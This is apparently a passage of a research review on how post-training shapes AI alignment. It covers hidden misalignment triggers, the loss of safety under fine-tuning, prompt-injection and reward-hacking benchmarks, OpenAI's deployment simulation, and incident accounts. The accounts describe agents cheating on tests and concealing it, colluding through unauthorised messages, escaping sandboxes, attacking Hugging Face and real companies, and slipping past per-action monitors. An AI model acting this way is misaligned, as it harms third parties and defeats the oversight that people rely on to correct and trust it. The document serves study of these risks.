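In another version, the labels were years, and the researchers trained the model on questions marked 2025 and then on questions marked 2026. It improved on each year in turn, but its accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero. A developer that regularly trains on its latest conversations could in principle face the same problem, with each round of training fixing only the failures already seen.

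Barzdukas and colleagues planted the characters themselves, so their experiment proves that this kind of failure is possible but provides little evidence of how often it arises naturally. They also found the same pattern with a 27-billion-parameter model, and when they replaced the artificial labels with two different question sets.

Their mathematics also suggests a more general problem. Suppose a model could follow either of two policies, one that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in situations like those in training. Both earn the same reward during training, so the reward does not favour the first. In the simplified mathematical model that Barzdukas and colleagues analyse, training increases the lead of whichever policy was more likely at the start. This is one reason to teach values before reinforcement learning begins. It is also a reason to vary the training situations,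 because the second policy loses reward, and eventually disappears, if training includes a situation where it behaves badly.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives a more natural example. It studied common remedies for emergent misalignment, starting with mixing the bad examples into a larger set of good ones. When 20% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4o was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful chat, less than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, 22% were misaligned. The code format resembled the bad training examples and brought back the behaviour the model had learned from them.

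They also took a model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on 10,000 good examples. Afterwards, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the code format, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The later training had removed most of the problem, but the remaining misalignment was rare and depended on a cue that few testers would think to include.

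Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn it as part of its character. This remedy also left hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers with such an instruction. When the instruction appeared again in testing, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

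### Data, size and distance

Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from how far, and in what way, the test situations differ from the training data. Learned values seem to carry over fairly easily to new subjects, since training on health conversations reduced cheating on code. They seem to carry over less easily from chat to work with tools. Claude 4's chat training did not prevent blackmail, and the effect of OpenAI's documents disappeared in agent tasks. However, the effect of Anthropic's advice conversations did carry over from chat to agents.

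The content of the data may explain that exception. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the model's own good judgement in hard cases, and the advice conversations showed the model reasoning through such cases. The examples that paired a staged temptation with a bare refusal showed only the right action, and OpenAI's documents described what other AIs had done. But Anthropic also got good results from stories about fictional AIs, which doesn't fit this pattern. A base model trained on such stories and then on general chats, without the documents about the constitution, gave in to staged temptations significantly less often than one trained only on the chats.

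The effect of model size is the hardest to judge. The models ranged from 1 billion parameters to commercial products, but the studies differed in too many other ways for a comparison of their results to be very informative. The best evidence comes from the Tülu 3 models, which were trained on the same example answers and showed accidental habits at every size. Intended values may not transfer equally well at every size, however, because a larger model might better understand the reasons behind an example and might also be better at telling one context from another.

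None of these experiments tested whether a model's values held up as well as a frontier model's in unfamiliar situations. The retrained Opus 4.8 checkpoint came close to the released version on one audit, but it has not been tested in situations as far from its training as those in these experiments.

### How later training can erode alignment

Further training can weaken even values that transfer well. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on claims may unintentionally make it less safe. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reports that researchers have seen safety decline in several families of models after fine-tuning on harmless data, and after adapting models to biomedicine, finance and law. One explanation is that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer. If a model's refusals depend on how its answer begins, training it to begin every answer helpfully could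 weaken them.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training on ordinary harmless data weakened refusals of harmful requests only modestly, but that training on some data with no harmful content weakened them a great deal. Screening the data may not help much because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, filters can catch openly harmful examples but miss harmless-looking ones that damage safety.

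Training a model on trait conversations might make it more resistant to later harmful fine-tuning. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned both their trait-trained model and a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. Both became much worse at health questions. On three broader alignment tests, the trait-trained model's score fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model. But only the trait-trained model had already had reinforcement learning, so its smaller drop may not be due to the trait conversations. The compute-matched baseline would have been a fairer comparison.

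Tice and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AIs survived further training on harmless data, but the documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction. Months of reinforcement learning on programming would be a harder test. The closest evidence is OpenAI's midtraining study, where the effect of the documents was hard to detect in most chat and agent tests after training on mathematics and code.

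The insurer can at least repeat its general safety tests after each round of fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that it should also run them in the format of its own training data. If some of the claims transcripts contain curt or misleading replies from staff, the fine-tuned model might respond kindly to a message about suicide in an ordinary chat but dismiss the same message in the "further details" box of a claim form.

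## How open-weight and frontier models compare in the same tests

An outside group that has post-trained a model can compare it with a frontier model by running both through the same tests. Several organisations already compare finished open-weight and closed models this way. Their comparisons can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the models differ in many other ways, but they show how large the gap currently is and in which kinds of test it appears.

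### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 soon after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Some of CAISI's tests covered agent hijacking, which is prompt injection through the material an agent reads. The agents worked in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI delivered each of four malicious tasks through all three kinds of material, for 12 combinations. For each model and combination, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on a development set, then ran the most successful one on separate test scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

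CAISI then used a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. This is consistent with Z.ai's training having covered well-known attacks more thoroughly than hijacking in general.

The evidence for a gap is thin, though, because the search used one malicious task and one kind of material. CAISI repeated it five times, which shows how much luck affects the search but not whether another task would have ranked the models differently. The clean record on public attacks is also limited evidence. If the 12 combinations were a random sample of possible ones, a model that resisted all 12 could still be vulnerable to 22% of the rest.

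CAISI found a similar contrast in refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also gave it ten agentic tasks in which it had up to 300 turns to build a working attack on a known software flaw. Nothing in these tasks was openly malicious, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

GLM-5.2 therefore seems to refuse mainly when a user states a bad purpose. It is debatable whether it should have refused the ten tasks, since security staff build such attacks to show that a flaw needs fixing. But the 30 requests alone would have been misleading about how much the model helps.

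Moonshot's Kimi K3 also carried out attacks when asked. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that US and UK government testers gave it access to a deliberately vulnerable imitation of a company network. It completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts, so its refusal training evidently did not stop it.

### Familiar tests and new ones

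Similar scores on well-known safety tests are weak evidence that open-weight models have closed the gap with frontier models. The cloud provider Ubicloud compared three open-weight models with a Claude model on such tests, and the Kimi and Nemotron models scored within 1.4 points of Claude. In one test, three of the four models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. Ubicloud points out that these tests are public and that developers optimise heavily against them. When nearly every model scores close to the maximum, the test can't distinguish well between them.

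A model that refuses familiar harmful requests can still comply under unfamiliar pressure. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under attack.

Tests of ability show a milder version of the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2's developers may have trained on material close to the public tests. The science questions may also be too easy to separate the two models.

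Task length also seems to affect how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and some long simulated attacks. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, but on the long attacks it only matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the long-attack comparison weaker because it used fewer scenarios.

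In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, takes this as a sign that open-weight models can look very strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. If that is true of conduct as well as ability, open-weight models may behave worse in rare situations, where a model has to rely on generalisation. But Anthropic competes with the makers of open-weight models, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests.

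### Gray Swan's comparison across developers

The most recent broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks with private test items. One benchmark measures reward hacking in ordinary tasks.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan runs each version five times. In one scenario, someone asks an agent to free up space in shared storage. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Further results appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

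| Model | Parameters | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 14.1% |
| Best of four open-weight models | Published | 16.6% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | Closed | 18.6% |
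| Worst of four open-weight models | Published | 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

The closed models vary much more than the open-weight ones. If an outside group's model cheated in 16.6% of runs, it would cheat less often than Gemini 4 Hydrogen but about 20 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. A claim to be "as good as the frontier" therefore means little unless the group names the model it has matched. Gemini 3.8 Flash is probably a poor choice for this comparison because it belongs to Google's line of faster and cheaper models.

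The order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. With only 25 scenarios, the averages also depend on a few situations. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. If the scenarios were a random sample, a model that never cheated in them could still cheat in 11% of similar situations.

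The models rank differently on prompt injection. InternetUA reports a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a 2.5% chance for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Claude models close behind. The chance is 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's recent models are therefore among the best at resisting hidden instructions, although some cheat fairly often when nobody is attacking them.

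These percentages depend on the number of attacks. If every attack had the same chance s of success, independently of the others, Kimi K3.1 Pro's result would mean

1 − (1 − s)^15 = 0.647

which gives an s of about 6.7%. The same calculation gives 0.16% for Gemini 4 Argon. Some attacks work much better than others, so these are only rough conversions, but they show why nobody should set a result for 15 attacks beside one for a single attempt.

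For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan reports how often a single attempt succeeds. Attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI instead ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one's safeguards reliably.

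Most of these tests are far too small to measure rare failures, but Gray Swan also runs much larger public contests. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break about two dozen models without knowing which model they were attacking. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About 200,000 attempts per model is enough to measure even rates well below 1% fairly precisely, although one person's attempts tend to be similar, which reduces the precision.

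Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, so if a group hired five people to attack its own model and a frontier one, the result could depend heavily on which five it hired. Even a contest this large doesn't measure how the models would handle an unusual message from someone who isn't trying to make them fail.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself. Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

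### Honesty and conduct at work

Most side-by-side comparisons measure refusals or resistance to attack. Far fewer test whether a model cuts corners on ordinary work when it can, or whether it reports doing so afterwards.

In July 2026, AISI tested five closed models for cheating on security exercises, which require finding hidden strings of text while following clear rules. All five tried to cheat, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most did not admit it when asked. The models also often left cheating out of their written reasoning, according to the security news site CyberScoop. AISI included no open-weight models, so the study can't show whether they are worse. But it does show that a model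 could be as honest as some recent frontier models and still conceal its cheating.

An earlier review by CAISI did include open-weight models. CAISI looked for cases in which a model had solved one of 40 security puzzles by finding the solution online. It found three cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for the open-weight models DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ. Four cases are too few to rank the models, and CAISI had run some models more often than others. A weaker model might also have no cases because it is worse at finding solutions online.

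Two frontier developers can also make different trade-offs on honesty. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined to answer factual questions less often than Claude models but invented facts more often, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. An outside group would have to decide which trade-off it wanted to match. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic said no single team could explore all the useful scenarios, which is a good reason for several organisations to design such comparisons.

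In everyday agent work, open-weight and frontier models probably came closest to parity in Lim and Neo's continued coding sessions, where their averages were nearly equal, but those sessions covered only three situations.

Longer tasks might reveal larger differences. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Some tasks form chains of different lengths, so a tester can see whether cheating becomes more common as the work goes on.

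### What else differs between the models

In its security and refusal tests, CAISI ran the closed models as the public receives them, with system-level safeguards on. It ran GLM-5.2 without such safeguards, as a company hosting its own copy might. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between the two, but it could overstate the difference due to post-training, because a separate classifier may have stopped some of the attacks that the closed models appeared to resist.

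CAISI also tested closed models with their system-level safeguards off, but only to measure ability. Testers could in principle use the same arrangement to compare trained behaviour alone, but most outside testers can't ask for it.

Anyone with an open-weight model's parameters can train away its refusals, and the original developer can't monitor users or withdraw the model. So even if the published model matched a frontier model in a test, the result would be little evidence of how altered copies behave.

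Open-weight and frontier models also differ in size and pre-training. *Guardrails Under Test*, a study of how models respond to requests related to terrorism, compared 23 open-weight models with four closed ones. The models ranged from 7 billion parameters to large flagships, so a difference between the two groups' averages would partly reflect size. A weaker model might score worse because it mistakes an instruction hidden in an email for one from its user, or better because it tries to follow the hidden instruction and fails.

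To account for differences in ability, an open-weight model can be compared with an older frontier model of similar ability. CAISI's security and refusal tests included Opus 4.6, a closed model with hacking ability similar to GLM-5.2's, so GLM-5.2's weaker results probably don't come only from lower ability. But ability is hard to match precisely. CAISI and AISI estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and NIST, CAISI's parent standards institute, warns that this estimate is less certain than those for other models.

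Developers also set different limits for their models. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models, but less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai may have tried to prevent such answers and failed, or it may have wanted the model to answer more of them. Only the first would be a failure of post-training by Z.ai's own standard. Agent hijacking is easier to compare because no developer wants its model to obey a stranger's hidden instruction. The same applies to deleting another team's file, which it is hard to imagine a developer intending.

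Small differences in settings can also change results. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model hosted by Moonshot with reasoning and a filter switched on, and hosted by a different company with both switched off. Because the host, the reasoning and the filter all changed together, a difference between the two sets of results can't be attributed to any one of them.

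### A fair test of post-training alone

A controlled experiment would start with two copies of one checkpoint, one given the frontier developer's post-training and the other given the outside group's. The testers would run both without filters, with the same system prompt, tools and reasoning effort, on situations that neither side had used in training or development. They would sample enough responses to each prompt to see whether the ranking changes. Red-teamers, human or automated, would get equal time on each model without knowing which one they were attacking. The testers would judge both models by the same written standard and report separately any cases where the two developers want different behaviour.

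The Opus 4.8 experiment came close to this but had no fresh audit at the end. An outside group can run such an experiment only if a frontier developer shares a checkpoint.

Some pairs of open-weight models come fairly close to isolating the effect of post-training. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Testing both on prompt injection or reward hacking would show how Moonshot's additional training changed the model's behavior. But that training included much more reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task, which also made the model more capable. A change in how often it cheats could therefore come from greater skill at finding shortcuts or from different values. Even if K3.1 Pro did better than K3, it could still be far behind frontier models.

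### From ordinary tasks to alignment in general

Even if all of Gray Swan's results are correct, they may not measure alignment in general. The reward hacking benchmark uses ordinary tasks with modest stakes, and a model that leaves another team's files alone might still help a manager hide an injury. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists deceiving users and manipulating safety tests as separate risks from reward hacking, and a model that scores well on one may not score well on the others.

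The visible result of a task can also be a poor guide to how the model achieved it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models simple text-based tasks with a visible score and a hidden safety objective. The models consistently earned high visible scores while doing worse on the hidden objective. Gray Swan partly addresses this problem by looking for the cheating itself, but the agents it tests may recognise that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less in peralice's experiment when told that it was taking a test, so Gray Swan's 4.1% for it might be lower than its cheating rate in real work.

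One can reply that small acts of cheating reveal something about how a model will act when more is at stake. Cawley (2026) quotes this view in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a report on Gray Swan's results. Some experiments support it. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that, after training only on examples of mild cheating, would cheat in ways that required serious harm and evading oversight. InternetUA also cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

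These experiments give a reason to worry about a model that cheats in 44% of ordinary tasks, because training that rewarded cheating may also have taught it broader misconduct. They don't show that a model that cheats in 0.8% of them is safe in unfamiliar situations, since its developer could have removed this kind of cheating without affecting other kinds of misconduct. The weak correlations that Jagadeesh and colleagues found between OpenAI's alignment tests also suggest that a good result on one test doesn't establish that a model will behave well in others. An outside group that matched GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's benchmark would remove one reason to doubt its model, but it would still have to test separately how the model responds to the email about the injury.

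## What replayed conversations and incidents reveal

People had to invent every situation in those side-by-side tests. A developer with many users can also draw situations from conversations people have already had with its earlier models. It can replay these conversations with a new model before release, then watch for misconduct once the model is in use. A few failures have also become known because models did real damage.

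### How OpenAI simulates a release

OpenAI calls its replay method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
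4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grading instructions, and count how often each kind appears. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and forecast rates of misbehaviour for the last three. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour they tracked, eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

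The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business customers, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so it would have missed the farmer's question about the goat, which came with a photograph.

### How good the forecasts were

For nine of the harmful-content categories, OpenAI could compare the simulation with its usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Across all tracked categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes. For smaller changes in harmful content, it was right in 8 of 14 cases, little better than guessing.

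Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some categories are always far more common than others, and any forecast that gets this general pattern right will correlate well with the real rates. For example, GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about 5. The published figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

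OpenAI had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat this simple forecast, but it did not. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better in the categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in 8 of 11. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed that it had revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team looked at the results, and had later fixed a typing error that made the simulation look more accurate than it was.

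The simulation's worst miss involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate more than tripled to 35.2. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, where it forecast a rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000 and the real rate was 207.

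OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the typical error in rates predicted from replayed conversations at a factor of 1.5, but the largest error was 21-fold. To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates. The largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay software and the live product rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since removed the difference it suspects was mainly responsible.

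The rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of this variation. Someone comparing one model's record in March with another's in June could mistake a change in users or instructions for a difference in training. Replaying the same conversations with both models avoids this problem.

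### What the sample is too small to catch

OpenAI also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for its audit to be likely to find it. For GPT-5.4, it audited about 700,000 real conversations after release. It assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the auditor would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. On these assumptions, the audit had at least a 95% chance of catching every new kind that occurred in at least 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. A kind at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and rarely fewer than ten.

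The audit found no new kinds of failure. But if its detection limit for all of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 were 2.9 in 100,000, a new kind of failure just below that rate could have occurred about 70,000 times a day. The limit is lower for misbehaviour already on the list, because the graders check for it specifically. Even so, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and targeted tests for such cases, and would probably need them for the email about the covered-up injury.

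Little evidence so far supports the assumption that the auditor detects any behaviour it encounters ten times. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT over this period. The audit would have caught it before release, but it was fairly common, and OpenAI calls the result limited evidence.

The simulation also replaces only one reply, so it would catch the shop assistant that gives in on the twelfth request only if the sampled conversation had already reached that point.

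Models' ability to recognise tests, which makes many other results hard to interpret, is much less of a problem here. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, the model labelled as tests 5.1% of the simulated conversations, 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary test sets.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and online services that change. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the results of the agent's actions. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the second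 model had access to the original session, the code as it was that day, records of earlier tool results and read-only copies of online services.

### Replaying public conversations

An outside group doesn't have such a store of private conversations, but it can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this at OpenAI with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They removed the last reply from each conversation, had a current model write a new one, and graded the new reply. Anyone can do the same with any model that accepts a conversation as input, even if its parameters aren't public.

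Because Sheahan and Carroll worked at OpenAI, they could check the results against private data. On average, the WildChat rates for recent models were within about a factor of three of the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The replay reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

The method worked much less well for six categories related to agent work, where the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few chances for a model to misreport what a tool did. Outsiders also usually can't read a frontier model's private reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned conduct only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

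A group interested in parity mainly wants to know which of two models behaves better. When OpenAI used WildChat to predict this for pairs of its own models, one category at a time, it was right 63.9% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but not accurate enough to decide between two models that behave about equally well.

Sheahan and Carroll then ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri uses elaborate scenarios to tempt models into misbehaving, while about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages. A model's behavior in ordinary conversations may be a good predictor of its behavior when the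 stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and excessive compliance. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious failures. GPT-5.4 was also judging models from its own developer, OpenAI, and the second judge the researchers used as a check was another OpenAI model.

### A model that OpenAI paused

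Replayed conversations help little when a new model can do things that earlier models could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that the company had suspended its employees' use of an experimental model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one task, the model was looking for a faster way to train a small language model, and OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The task came from a public contest in which entrants were asked to publish on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model published there instead, although its environment was supposed to prevent outside access. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several other entrants had already seen it and built on the idea. In another task, the model tried to get other systems'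 private solutions.

OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods. Many of its controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a sequence that nobody would have approved if each step looked acceptable. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step when they met an obstacle. A model can therefore behave well in a rare situation because it lacks persistence, and behave worse as it becomes more capable. This complicates comparisons between a weaker open-weight model and a frontier one, since the weaker model may look better behaved only because it gives up sooner.

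After pausing the model, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews a whole session, can pause it, and alerts the user.

OpenAI then replayed a small number of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried, for no good reason, to get into other employees' machines and failed. Some employers would consider that more serious than OpenAI did. OpenAI gives no counts, and the replay mainly tested the monitor, so it is weak evidence about how much the retraining achieved. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention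 of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access, which is encouraging but covers a short period of restricted use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face that same month was far more serious. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with Redwood Research.

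OpenAI was running a security test in which each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw, alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to contact one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the other 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

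The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could disguise their cheating. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face went beyond their task. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents active on their message board in the hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it when another agent posted "GO".

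No earlier test had combined the conditions that led to this. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they reasoned. They could also share discoveries, so the group achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, which a test of one agent at a time would not have shown.

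OpenAI later found that two warning signs, unauthorised communication and probing of its systems, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Reinforcement learning rewarded some of the probing, so post-training may have helped to create the failure. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning, were not running on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

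The models were also running without most of the protections that customers' copies have. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The finished product is therefore less dangerous than the incident suggests. But much of its good behavior in this situation comes from those instructions and software, which an outside group that matched only the trained model would have to supply itself.

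METR's account has limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also set the period they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this as 7 to 13 July, and almost all the data came from those days. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the later attack on OpenAI's own systems was therefore out of scope, as were the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material because there was far too much for people to read. They found mistakes in its work, and they could not rule out that it had misled them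 about an incident involving other copies of itself.

### Claude models in real systems

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, but it had missed a fourth because its search left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other case as serious.

In all four incidents, a Claude model was working on a security exercise built by the same outside company. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error in the exercise had given it access.

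| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public site, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and copied and changed user records | The company's system stopped responding |
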